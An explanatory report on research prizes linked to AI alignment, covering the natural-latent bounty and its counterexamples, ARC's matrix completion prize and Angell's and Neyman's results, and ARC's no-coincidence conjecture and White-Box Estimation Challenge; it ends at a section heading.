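The first term on the right is at most Cε because Ω is maximal, and the second is at most ε because Λ mediates. The third is at most 2Cε, since Ω is nearly a function of the observables and X₂ adds little about it once X₁ is known. Ω would therefore be a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most (3C + 1)ε.

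In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell mention other uses they had in mind: a new version of the telephone theorem and an easier way to compute natural latents numerically.

### The exact case

When ε = 0, the proof is short. It uses a graph with one point for each value of X₁ and one for each value of X₂, and an edge between two points if those values can occur together. The maximal redund is the connected component containing the observed pair.

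Suppose X₁ takes the values 1 to 4, X₂ takes the values A to D, and six pairs are equally likely: 1A, 1B, 2B, 3C, 4C and 4D. The graph has two components, {1, 2, A, B} and {3, 4, C, D}.

Let Γ be any exact redund. Seeing only X₁ = 1, seeing only A, and seeing the pair 1A must all lead to the same probabilities for Γ. The same is true of the pairs 1B and 2B, so 1, 2, A and B all lead to the same probabilities for Γ. Γ therefore depends on the observables only through the component, and someone who knows the component learns nothing more about the observables from Γ. The component is also a redund, because either observable alone determines it.

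In this example the component has 1 bit of entropy, but X₁ and X₂ have 1.25 bits of mutual information. The other 0.25 bits come from correlation inside the components. So a maximal redund can exist even when no exact natural latent does.

Now suppose the pair 2C occurs once in a thousand draws. It joins the two components into one, so every exact redund is independent of the observables. The old division into two groups is still nearly a redund, though. If we define the group by X₁, someone who sees only X₂ has an average uncertainty of less than 0.01 bits about it.

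The graph records which pairs are possible but not how likely they are. Deleting the rare pair would fix this example, but there is no general rule for which pairs to delete. If the observables are strings of 1,000 random bits, every pair of strings is extremely rare.

One reader suggested constructing Ω by bundling all the redunds into a single variable. The posters replied that this was the right idea and worked in the exact case, where every error is zero. They said the approximate case needed a different construction, because the bundle could have far more entropy given the observables than any single redund. With a thousand redunds, for example, errors of ε each may add up to 1,000ε.

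### Gács–Körner common information

Information theorists have studied the exact case since 1973, when Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much randomness two people can extract from correlated data without communicating. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012) describes the answer as the entropy of the largest variable that each person can compute with certainty from their own data. This is the entropy of the component in the graph.

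The quantity is very sensitive to noise. Two identical fair bits have 1 bit of common information. If the second is replaced with a fresh coin flip 1% of the time, the common information falls to zero, while the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, as *two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out. Karakasis and Saad (2026) write in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that the common information is zero for most distributions of practical interest. *On the Duality of Additivity and Tensorization* (2015) recounts Hans Witsenhausen's result that two people whose observations have no explicit common part cannot extract even one shared random bit, however many independent samples they receive.

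Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran wanted to measure information that is "almost common", which the Gács–Körner quantity omits. For each possible latent they recorded three numbers, which are the mediation error and the two redundancy errors of a stochastic natural latent. They proved that if some latent makes all three zero, then there is a latent that mediates exactly and that either observable alone determines. This is the zero-error case of the first conjecture, proved 13 years before Wentworth and Lorell offered money for the approximate version.

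The overlap made one commenter on the bounty pessimistic. The commenter had spent some time on nearly the same problem and regarded it as a generalization of Gács–Körner common information. Information theorists had long tried to define the information that several variables share redundantly, but in the commenter's view they had found only special cases and ad hoc definitions. Another reader was drawn to the problem because it needed little background, its goal was one precise theorem, and probably only a handful of people had worked on it.

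The pessimistic commenter proposed testing the conjecture numerically by generating many sets of random variables, training a function Ω to have as much entropy as possible while remaining a redund, and then training rival redunds to differ from Ω and from one another. If Ω still contained the rivals' information about the observables, the conjecture would look plausible, at least for the distributions people were likely to encounter. Nobody in the thread reported running the test, and the commenter soon found an apparent counterexample.

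### Many noisy copies of a bit

The commenter suggested that shared and private information can be impossible to separate, which they called "toxic". Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong with probability p. A redund that copies X₁ contains everything the two bits share, but also some information that X₂ lacks. Its redundancy error is ε = h(p), where h(p) is the entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability p. For p = 1%, this is 0.081 bits.

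Now let X₁ be a string of n independent fair bits and X₂ a noisy copy of the whole string. Each bit of X₁ is still a redund with error ε, so Ω has to contain most of the information in each of the n bits. But each bit seems to add some private information to Ω, so the error of Ω should grow with n, while the conjecture limits it to Cε.

The commenter noticed that the argument did not rule out a cleverly chosen Ω that keeps most of the shared information while its private information falls almost to zero. The commenter thought this was obviously impossible but annoying to prove, and gave the proof low priority. They posted an attempted proof by OpenAI's model o3, with a warning that they had not checked it.

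The gap is easiest to close if we compute Ω from X₁ alone, perhaps with some added randomness. When noise flips 1% of a string of fair bits, the noisy string keeps at most 0.98², or about 96%, of the original's information about Ω. At least 4% of the information that Ω contains about X₁ is therefore missing from X₂ and counts as redundancy error. With C = 3, this error can be at most 0.24 bits, so Ω can contain only about 6 bits of information about X₁, however long the string is. But maximality allows at most 0.24 bits of uncertainty about each bit of X₁, so Ω needs at least 0.76 bits of information per position, which exceeds the 6-bit limit once the string has nine positions (6.8 bits).

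For an Ω that may depend on both strings, the missing step follows from a theorem in Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, which appeared two years before the bounty and has no connection with it:

1. For any latent over n independent copies of a pair, there is a latent over one copy whose three errors are each at most 1/n as large. If the redundancy errors of Ω stay below Cε, the corresponding errors for one copy are below Cε/n and vanish as n grows.
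2. In the limit, the one-copy latent is an exact redund. All four pairs of bits can occur, so the graph is connected and the latent contains no information about the bits. Its mediation error is then their full mutual information, 1 − ε.
3. Maximality requires the opposite. If at most Cε of uncertainty remains about each bit of X₁, the mediation error of Ω is at most nCε, or Cε per copy.

The last two steps contradict each other whenever Cε is less than 1 − ε. For any C, we can reduce the noise until ε is small enough for this, and then make the strings long enough.

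| Chance that a bit is wrong | ε (bits) | Values of C ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | below 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.081 | below 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | below 87 |

So the commenter's construction refutes the conjecture, although the 10% noise in this report's usual example would be too high to rule out C = 2. The distribution could plausibly arise in practice, since two noisy recordings of the same digital signal look much like it.

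### A second counterexample

A later commenter posted another counterexample, along with a preprint and code. X₁ is again a string of n fair bits. X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, except that the whole copy is erased with probability ε.

Each bit of X₁ is a redund with error ε, because X₂ leaves it uncertain only when an erasure happens. Ω must therefore nearly determine every bit. Ω must also be almost independent of whether an erasure happened, since X₁ contains no information about that. So when X₂ is blank, Ω still reveals most of the string, and someone who sees only X₂ lacks nearly n bits of information about Ω. Erasures happen with probability ε, so the redundancy error is roughly nε. For any C, the argument works once ε is small enough and n is large enough.

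Setting Ω equal to X₂ doesn't solve the problem. Ω is then blank after an erasure too, but it also reveals whether an erasure happened, which adds h(ε) bits of redundancy error. For ε = 0.001, this is more than 11ε, and the multiple grows without limit as ε shrinks.

Neither counterexample contradicts the first conjecture, which Lorell has since proved. That conjecture applies only when some latent also meets the mediation condition. For the noisy strings, no latent meets it with a small redundancy error, because Csirmaz's theorem implies that the smallest total error grows in proportion to n.

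### Suggested repairs

The first commenter proposed letting the redundancy error of Ω grow with the amount of shared information Ω contains. A related suggestion was to judge every redund by the fraction of its entropy that is shared, so that a larger redund could contain more private information.

Both changes deal with the noisy strings. For 1,000 bits with 1% noise, a copy of X₁ has a redundancy error of 81 bits, which is only 8% of its entropy, the same fraction as for a single bit. The copy would then qualify as a maximal redund. But two agents who each see one string would usually disagree about Ω in around ten places. This may be acceptable for a large shared concept, but it is a much weaker guarantee than Wentworth and Lorell asked for. Nobody in the thread proved that the revised version holds in general.

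The commenter also guessed that maximal redunds exist only for variables with a suitable structure, such as a sparse hierarchy of causes, and that physics might produce mostly variables of this kind. A theorem like that would need a precise condition, which the thread doesn't provide. A bound might also hold with a constant that depends on the number of values the observables can take. The two counterexamples don't rule this out, because both need longer strings to rule out larger values of C.

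### What remains of the $1,000

Wentworth and Lorell reduced the offer to $500 on 22 August 2025, when they believed they had proved the first conjecture themselves. They left the notice unchanged after Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in their proof two months later. Lorell's 2026 proof removed the reason for the second $500.

The notice still offers $500 for a proof, but nobody can prove the statement with a fixed constant. A solver could still claim the discretionary payment for a counterexample. The second commenter asked the posters how they would judge the erasure example under that provision. The posters don't appear to have answered publicly, and there is no record of a payment to either commenter.

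## The Alignment Research Center's matrix completion prize

In May 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for the answer to each of two questions about matrices with missing entries. Slow methods for filling in such matrices already existed, and both questions were about whether a much faster one was possible. Nobody fully answered either question. ARC paid $1,500 for partial results and dropped the requirement that had prompted the questions.

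### PSD matrices and missing entries

A positive semidefinite (PSD) matrix is a symmetric matrix B for which vᵀBv, the sum of vᵢvⱼBᵢⱼ over all i and j, is at least zero for every vector v. The standard example is the matrix of covariances of some random variables. In that case, vᵀBv is the variance of the variables' sum with weights v, which can't be negative.

A PSD completion fills in the missing entries of a matrix so that the result is PSD. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give a small example in which nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z:

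| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.9 | ? |
| Y | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Z | ? | 0.9 | 1 |

If x is the missing number, the determinant of the matrix is −(x − 1)(x − 0.62). A PSD matrix can't have a negative determinant, so x must lie between 0.62 and 1, and every value in that range works. The lower limit can also be found geometrically. With ones on the diagonal, the other entries of a PSD matrix are the cosines of angles between arrows of length 1. A cosine of 0.9 means an angle of about 26°. If X and Z are each 26° from Y, they are at most about 52° from each other, so the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.62.

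Some partly filled matrices have no PSD completion at all:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| 3 | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | ? | 1 | 1 |

A cosine of 1 means that two arrows point the same way, so arrows 1, 2, 3 and 4 must all point the same way. But the entry −1 requires arrows 1 and 4 to point in opposite directions. The largest fully known blocks are 2×2 and all of them are PSD, so the contradiction appears only when the entries around the whole loop, from 1 to 4 and back, are considered together.

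The known entries form a graph with a point for each row and an edge between two points if the entry between them is known. Loops in this graph make the general problem hard. If every loop of four or more points has a shortcut across it (the graph is "chordal"), a completion exists whenever all the fully known blocks are PSD. Laurent's *Polynomial Instances of the Positive Semidefinite and Euclidean Distance Matrix Completion Problems* (2000) gave polynomial-time algorithms for graphs that become chordal when a fixed number of edges is added, such as the 4×4 example, which needs one.

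### The two questions

ARC's first question was whether an algorithm can decide if a PSD completion exists, given m entries of an n×n matrix, including the whole diagonal. The second, which ARC called fast "approximate squaring", was whether an algorithm can take a fully known n×n matrix A and find some PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in m chosen positions. In both cases the algorithm has to work in only about nm steps, even if an adversary chooses the positions.

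In the second question, a completion always exists because AAᵀ is PSD (vᵀAAᵀv is the squared length of Aᵀv). Computing all of AAᵀ takes a full matrix multiplication, but a single entry takes about n steps, so the m known entries take about nm. ARC was therefore asking whether one can complete the matrix in roughly the time it takes to compute the known entries. With a million rows and ten known entries in each, nm is 10¹³ steps, compared with 10¹⁸ for ordinary matrix multiplication.

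The first version of the offer also allowed missing diagonal entries. ARC thought this made no difference, because one could always put a huge number in an empty diagonal position and ignore that row. A commenter replied with a 2×2 matrix B with diagonal (?, 0) and 1 in the other two entries. For v = (1, −t), vᵀBv equals ? − 2t, which is negative for large enough t whatever the missing number is. ARC then changed the question so that the diagonal is always known.

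Existing methods were much slower than the target. In the comments, ARC estimated that deciding the first question with semidefinite programming, a standard technique for optimizing over PSD matrices, would take about as long as √m matrix multiplications. One commenter thought it could be done in the time of a single multiplication, up to a factor that depends on the precision, by using a version of Newton's method to find the completion with the largest determinant. In the 3×3 example, that completion has 0.81 in the corner. ARC agreed that this might work but expected that beating matrix multiplication would require a fundamentally different approach.

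### Heuristic estimators

The questions came from ARC's search for a heuristic estimator, a procedure that would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, then return a best guess and revise it as people added arguments. It would be similar to a proof checker but less strict, since a proof checker only accepts or rejects a claim. ARC hoped to use one on quantities such as the variance of a neural network's output, where proofs are usually too hard to find.

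*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any calculations, every value from 0 to 9 is equally likely for each digit, so the estimate for the sum of the twenty digits is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Once the estimator has proofs for all twenty digits, it returns the exact sum, 78.

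Among other properties, ARC wanted estimates to be linear, meaning that the estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates for its parts. ARC also wanted them to respect proofs, meaning that if an argument contains a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate is at least zero too.

In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues found that a natural method breaks the second rule. The method assumes that quantities are unrelated until an argument shows otherwise, so it treats unknown covariances as zero. In the 3×3 example, the variance of X − 2Y + Z is

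6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2x = −1.2 + 2x

With x = 0, the estimated variance is −1.2. Replacing negative estimates with zero would break linearity, because the estimates for the parts would still add up to −1.2. It would also amount to assuming, without reason, that the unknown part exactly cancels the known part.

A better guess for the corner is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the value given by the highest-entropy distribution that fits the known covariances. The estimated variance is then 0.42. The same rule works for a longer chain of variables, each with a covariance of 0.9 with the next. For five variables added with alternating signs, filling in zeros gives a variance of −2.2, while multiplying along the chain gives about 1.06. The calculation takes linear time if the known entries form a chain or a tree. Christiano and colleagues knew of no comparably fast method for patterns with loops, and the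 prize was for finding one or showing that none exists.

The connection with the second question is easier to see if A is treated as one layer of a network that receives independent random inputs with variance 1. The entries of AAᵀ are then the covariances of the layer's outputs. The next layer takes many weighted sums of those outputs, and the sum with weights v has variance vᵀAAᵀv. If an argument computes m of the covariances, then by linearity its variance estimates for all v must have the form vᵀBv for a single matrix B, which should match AAᵀ in the m known entries. ARC wanted these estimates to be non-negative for every v, which means that B must be PSD.

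### Why the precision matters

Computers round numbers, so ARC allowed a small tolerance ε. An algorithm could treat a matrix B as PSD if all its eigenvalues were at least −ε, which means that vᵀBv is at least −ε for every v of length 1. The 4×4 example still has no acceptable completion, because every completion has an eigenvalue of −0.41 or lower.

The running time could grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of 1/ε. Going from three correct digits to six doubles the running time if it is proportional to the logarithm, but multiplies it by a thousand if it is proportional to 1/ε.

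High precision is hard to avoid in this problem. If v gives each of the n variables a weight of 1 or −1, its squared length is n, so the tolerance lets the estimated variance fall as low as −εn. Keeping it above −1 requires ε to be about 1/n. An algorithm that takes nm/ε steps would then take n²m steps. Since m is at least n, that is at least as many as the n³ steps that ordinary dense methods take.

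ARC relaxed its requirements while the contest was running. It wrote in the comments that it strongly suspected the logarithmic version of the first question was unsolvable. It would instead give an award for an algorithm that took about nm/ε steps and only had to distinguish inputs with no PSD completion from inputs with a PSD completion whose smallest eigenvalue is at least ε times its largest. It also advised against starting work on the problem because it did not expect new entries to win anything.

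### What people sent in

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) closed the contest on 20 December 2023. According to its *Matrix completion prize results*, ARC received several useful submissions but no complete solution, and made three awards of $500.

Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos shared one for an argument that logarithmic dependence on ε would be hard to achieve. They started from a simpler task, finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that is mostly zeros. There are two obvious methods:

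- One can multiply a vector by the matrix again and again. Each multiplication takes only about m steps, but the number of multiplications grows as a power of 1/ε.
- One can square the matrix repeatedly. The number of squarings grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but the matrix soon fills up with nonzero entries and each squaring becomes a full matrix multiplication.

Bagchi and Stavrianos then argued that the first question seems to contain this task. A natural candidate for the completion fills every empty entry with zero, and testing whether it is PSD means finding its smallest eigenvalue, which is no easier than finding the largest.

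They said that this suggests the difficulty but doesn't prove it. In the 3×3 example, putting zero in the corner gives an eigenvalue of about −0.27 even though good completions exist, so testing that candidate doesn't settle the question. The Lanczos algorithm, a refined version of the first method, needs at most n multiplications in exact arithmetic, which would fit within nm steps, but rounding error is an obstacle.

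Shalev Ben-David received $500 for a reduction to computing the γ₂ norm, a measure of how complicated a matrix is. Each way of writing the matrix as a product UV gives a number, the length of the longest row of U times the length of the longest column of V. The γ₂ norm is the smallest of these numbers.

The rows of U and the columns of V are two groups of arrows, and each entry of the matrix is the inner product of an arrow from one group with an arrow from the other. A γ₂ norm of at most 1 therefore means that a larger, partly filled matrix has a PSD completion. This larger matrix has ones on the diagonal, the given matrix between the two groups, and unknown off-diagonal entries within each group. The 4×4 example has this form, with rows 1 and 3 in one group and rows 2 and 4 in the other. The block between the groups has γ₂ norm √2, so the example has no PSD completion. Dividing the four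 known covariances by √2 reduces the norm to 1, and a completion then exists with neighbouring arrows 45° apart. Convex programming can compute the γ₂ norm in polynomial time, but that alone is a much weaker bound than nm steps.

The third award went to Elad Hazan, a computer scientist at Princeton who works on optimization, for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a relevant paper. The announcement doesn't describe the problem.

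One commenter thought the first question was probably NP-hard because of a theorem by Eisenberg-Nagy, Laurent and Varvitsiotis in *Complexity of the positive semidefinite matrix completion problem with a rank constraint* (2012). They proved that, for any fixed k of 2 or more, it is NP-hard to decide whether a matrix has a PSD completion of rank at most k, which means geometrically that the arrows must fit into k dimensions. ARC's questions set no such limit, and the commenter withdrew the suggestion. Without the limit, the average of any two PSD completions is also a PSD completion, and this convexity lets semidefinite programming work.

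Another commenter solved the second question for the case where the diagonal doesn't have to match. For each requested entry, the method places the 2×2 block of AAᵀ containing that entry in a matrix of zeros, then sums these matrices. The result is PSD and matches every requested entry off the diagonal, but the diagonal entries of overlapping blocks add together. In a covariance matrix, this inflates the variances. In the 3×3 example, Y has a variance of 2 instead of 1. The method therefore doesn't address the main problem.

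### Angell's algorithm

In the announcement, Christiano guessed that polynomial dependence on the precision was achievable but still challenging. About three weeks later, Rico Angell of the University of Massachusetts Amherst proposed algorithms with this dependence. In *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (2024), Angell treats both questions as semidefinite programs and looks for a certificate that no completion exists.

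A certificate is a PSD matrix Y with zeros wherever the original matrix has missing entries. If we multiply each entry of Y by the matching entry of a PSD completion and add up the products, the sum can't be negative. Because of the zeros in Y, we can calculate this sum from the known entries alone. If it is negative, there is no PSD completion.

For the 4×4 example, let Y have 1.5 on the diagonal, −1 in positions 12, 23 and 34, 1 in position 14, and zeros in the two missing places. This matrix is PSD. The diagonal contributes 4 × 1.5 = 6 to the sum, and the other known entries, each appearing twice, contribute −8. The total is −2, so no completion exists.

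Angell's method improves a candidate certificate in rounds, and each round mainly requires one extreme eigenvector of a matrix with about m nonzero entries. The Lanczos algorithm finds it quickly because it only ever multiplies that matrix by vectors. The running times, leaving out logarithmic factors, are:

| Question | Steps |
|---|---|
| Does a completion exist? | the smaller of nm/ε and m/ε^1.5 |
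| Approximate squaring | n√m/ε², plus the smaller of nm/ε² and m/ε^2.5 |

For approximate squaring, the method returns a matrix that is exactly PSD but may differ from the known entries by a total of about ε. This is as good as what ARC asked for, because replacing those entries with the known values changes each eigenvalue by at most ε.

These times omit a factor that can depend on n, so they may not beat the target of nm even with ε fixed. The number of rounds is proportional to the square of the steepest slope the method may encounter, and the bound on that slope grows with the sum of the diagonal entries. With ones on the diagonal, that sum is n, so the omitted factor could be as large as n², which would cancel the advantage over dense methods.

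The proof for the first question also has a gap. It assumes that the function being minimized has a lowest point, but if no completion exists, there isn't one, because doubling a certificate doubles its negative total. One can probably repair the argument by measuring how close any PSD matrix comes to the known entries, but the number of rounds then seems to grow as 1/ε², as in the second question. Angell's paper is therefore a plausible route to polynomial dependence on the precision, but it doesn't fully establish that dependence on ARC's terms. No later paper appears to have settled either question.

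### Neyman's hardness result

ARC concluded that there was probably no simple solution it had overlooked, and that ensuring a non-negative quadratic would be algorithmically hard. It no longer expected a natural heuristic estimator to have that property. A theorem by Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, suggested the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) considers logical circuits that take a string of bits and either accept or reject it. The estimator estimates what fraction of inputs a circuit accepts.

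Neyman asked for an estimator that is linear, respects proofs, and always gives estimates between 0 and 1. Linear here means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of the estimates with one input bit fixed at 0 and at 1. Neyman proved that no polynomial-time estimator can satisfy all three conditions unless P = PP, which hardly any complexity theorist believes. If P = PP were true, computers could efficiently count the solutions of any logical formula.

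The proof shows how to make such an estimator count solutions. It uses a formula of k clauses that must all hold. Each clause mentions three variables, some of them negated, and fails for one of their eight possible settings. A single circuit takes the values of the variables and the pattern of negations as input, and accepts if the formula is true.

1. If we choose the negations at random, each clause holds with probability 7/8, independently of the others. The circuit therefore accepts a fraction (7/8)^k of all inputs. This is easy to prove, and the estimator has to respect the proof.
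2. For each clause, there are eight ways to fix its three negations and its three variables so that the clause fails. The circuit then rejects however we set the rest of the input. Eight short proofs per clause force the estimator to return 0 in all these cases.
3. By linearity, each of those zeros is an average of the estimates for individual inputs. The individual estimates can't be negative, so they must all be 0. Every rejected input therefore gets an estimate of exactly 0.
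4. Accepted inputs can get at most 1. The average over all inputs has to be (7/8)^k, which is possible only if every accepted input gets exactly 1.
5. The estimator is now right about every input. By linearity, it also returns the exact fraction of solutions for any particular pattern of negations.

A formula with 100 clauses needs only 801 short proofs. The difficulty is that the estimator must keep exponentially many estimates non-negative at once, without a separate argument for each.

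Neyman's theorem shows that a general estimator can't respect every proof that something holds "for all x". If ARC had kept that requirement for matrices, it would have been asking for a special case with no general rule behind it. The theorem doesn't prove that ARC's matrix questions are hard. Circuits are far more general than quadratic functions, and semidefinite programming already finds PSD completions in polynomial time, though more slowly than ARC wanted.

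### The weaker requirement

ARC now requires only that the estimator, when given a proof that vᵀAAᵀv is non-negative for a particular v, return a non-negative estimate for that v. The estimator no longer has to do so for every v in advance. Linearity still holds, so a matrix B still determines the estimates, but B need not be PSD and may change whenever someone supplies a new proof.

In the 3×3 example, the estimator may begin with 0 in the corner, which gives an estimated variance of −1.2 for the weights (1, −2, 1). Once somebody asks about these weights and supplies the proof that the variance can't be negative, the estimator has to raise the corner to at least 0.6. That is still too low for a PSD matrix, because the weights (1, −1.8, 1) give −0.04. The estimator doesn't have to correct this until somebody points it out, and then it must raise the corner to at least 0.62.

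Neyman gave a polynomial-time algorithm that meets the weaker requirement for circuits. It collects all the linear constraints that the arguments prove, adds the ones that follow from linearity, and uses linear programming to find a set of estimates that satisfies them all. But it takes whichever solution it finds, so its estimates are partly arbitrary. Choosing the centre of the region of possible solutions seems more principled, but then adding a circuit can change the estimates for other circuits even when we have learned nothing about them. For three circuits about which nothing is known, the centre gives each an estimate of 1/2. If we add a fourth circuit that accepts when all three accept, along with the constraints that any such circuit must satisfy, the estimates for the first three each rise to 14/25.

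The weaker requirement is therefore achievable, but it is too weak to pick out a good estimator. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues proposed a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the square-root example, before the estimator is given the first digit, its best guess about its next estimate should be 90, its current estimate. They also tried a testable version, in which errors must average to zero over a known set of problems and be uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. For one basic problem, estimating the average product of several normally distributed variables, they proved that computing a linear estimator that meets this condition exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. An approximate version is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors.

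## The Alignment Research Center's later problems on heuristic estimation

ARC kept searching for a heuristic estimator after dropping the non-negativity requirement, and it later put two more problems from that search to outsiders. It published a conjecture in February 2025 with no prize, and in 2026 it held a contest with a leaderboard and more than $100,000 in prizes.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

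Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π, but most mathematicians believe it. If 3 kept turning up 11% of the time for no reason, that would be an outrageous coincidence. The mathematician Timothy Gowers generalized this into the principle that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason, though perhaps not a proof.

Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to make the idea exact for reversible circuits, which are logic circuits that never send two inputs to the same output. A circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, a polynomial-time algorithm that reads a circuit together with a string of advice, such that:

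- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept

Property P is the coincidence, because a circuit that scrambled its inputs at random would almost never have it. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A random circuit would send about 1,024 of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that it would send none there is about e^−1024, or one in 10^445. For general n, the chance is about e^(−2^n).

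If circuits behaved like random scramblers, there would be far too few of them for us to expect even one to have the property. ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n small gates. At n = 30 there are at most about e^573,000 of these, and each would have the property with probability about e^−1,070,000,000.

Yet some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that inverts every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones, and the advice string can include this fact. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some such structure, and that a short string can always describe it.

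Unlike a proof checker, the verifier V can accept some circuits that lack property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n settings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, so the chance that none of them still ends in n zeros after scrambling is about 1/e, or 37%. V should accept any circuit with this structure, even though most of them lack P.

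### Why the conjecture says 99%

If the 99% were replaced with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every logical formula without a solution has a short proof that it has none. The connection comes from encoding a formula as a circuit that reads a candidate solution from its first n bits and inverts its last n bits unless the candidate works. This circuit has property P exactly when the formula has no solution.

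ARC doesn't believe that NP = coNP, and a reader asked why the conjecture should be any more plausible than that. ARC answered that 99% of random objects look random, but not all do. V can accept a circuit as soon as it finds any structure that might produce property P, without working out whether it does.

ARC had discarded several earlier versions. In one, the coincidence was a circuit that always outputs 1, but a verifier could handle that without advice by trying a few inputs. Another, about counting triangles in graphs, turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason. The current conjecture becomes trivial if circuits are made only of Toffoli gates, a common reversible gate. One reader noticed that such a circuit always sends all zeros to all zeros, so it can't have property P. ARC avoids this by suggesting circuits whose gates are drawn from all 40,320 reversible functions on three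 bits.

### A conjecture that money might not help with

ARC's interest comes from neural networks. A trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random network would, which is also too surprising to be luck. ARC wants an explanation that an algorithm can use, for example to estimate how often the network will fail badly, even if no person could understand the explanation. ARC described its belief in the conjecture as partly "load-bearing" for its belief in the whole agenda, and said a refutation might make it change direction.

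Even so, the announcement offers no money. A bounty for a proof would probably have been useless, because ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. ARC thought it more realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works.

One reader argued that nobody could refute the conjecture either, since any proof that a family of circuits has property P could serve as the advice for those circuits. ARC replied that this argument rules out only refutations that exhibit the circuits. Somebody might still prove that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

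ARC had already stopped working directly on the conjecture when it published it, and no proof or refutation appears to have come out since. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, a post by an outsider, proves that the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself under an extra assumption. One reader saw no reason why the assumption should be true.

### What critics said

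According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter argued that most true statements about programs, such as "this program halts after exactly 100 steps", have no explanation shorter than running the program.

ARC agreed about such cases but did not consider them outrageous. If specifying an event with a 1% chance takes 10 bits, there are 1,024 such events, and about ten should happen by luck. Only an excess over that number needs an explanation, and ARC chose property P so that the expected number is practically zero. This answers the example, but the calculation assumes that circuits without structure behave like random scramblers, which is close to what the conjecture asserts. ARC's direct evidence is that small circuits with property P have very obvious structure, but large ones may not.

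A mathematician finished a three-month work trial at ARC believing that its attempt to combine logic and statistics in one formal language was a mistake. They later changed their mind because of the conjecture, since a circuit's behaviour may be explained partly by a proof and partly by a statistical regularity. They still expected cryptography to cause trouble, because a circuit can behave surprisingly for a reason that nobody can find without a secret key.

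Cryptography doesn't refute the conjecture, because the advice may contain the key. But the conjecture guarantees only that the advice exists, and ARC would need to find it for a real network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Michael Winer, describes how ARC hopes to do so. ARC would watch a network during training, detect structure as it forms, and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. That seems easier than decoding a finished network, though ARC doesn't yet have the tools for it.

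### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

By 2026 ARC's research centred on what it calls the matching sampling principle. This is the claim that, for any type of network, there is an estimator that works from the weights and does at least as well, on average over random networks, as running the network on sample inputs. ARC wants the estimator to be "mechanistic". Winer admits that nobody at ARC has a clear definition of the word, but it is usually taken to mean that the estimator must never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole network or any part of it.

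In 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* introduced a contest on one case of the principle, run with the competition platform AIcrowd. An entrant's program receives the weights of a random network and must estimate the average value of each output when the inputs are independent normal variables. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The score depends on the mean squared error and the number of arithmetic operations used, up to a fixed budget. Entrants may use any method, including sampling.

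| Round | Units per layer | Layers | Operations allowed | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

Running a network once takes about two operations per weight, so the budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs in every round. Averaging those runs is the method to beat, but halving its typical error takes four times as many runs.

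For a unit in the first layer, the average can be calculated exactly. Its weighted sum of normal inputs is also normal, and if the sum has mean 0 and variance 1, the average after ReLU is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. An estimate from 65,000 samples would still have a typical error of about 0.002. Later layers are harder because their sums are only approximately normal. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, carries the means and covariances from layer to layer, along with higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one.

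The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that mechanistic estimation beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the operations. The method breaks down as networks get deeper, and ARC ran a contest to find improvements.

### Prizes for ideas, and code by language models

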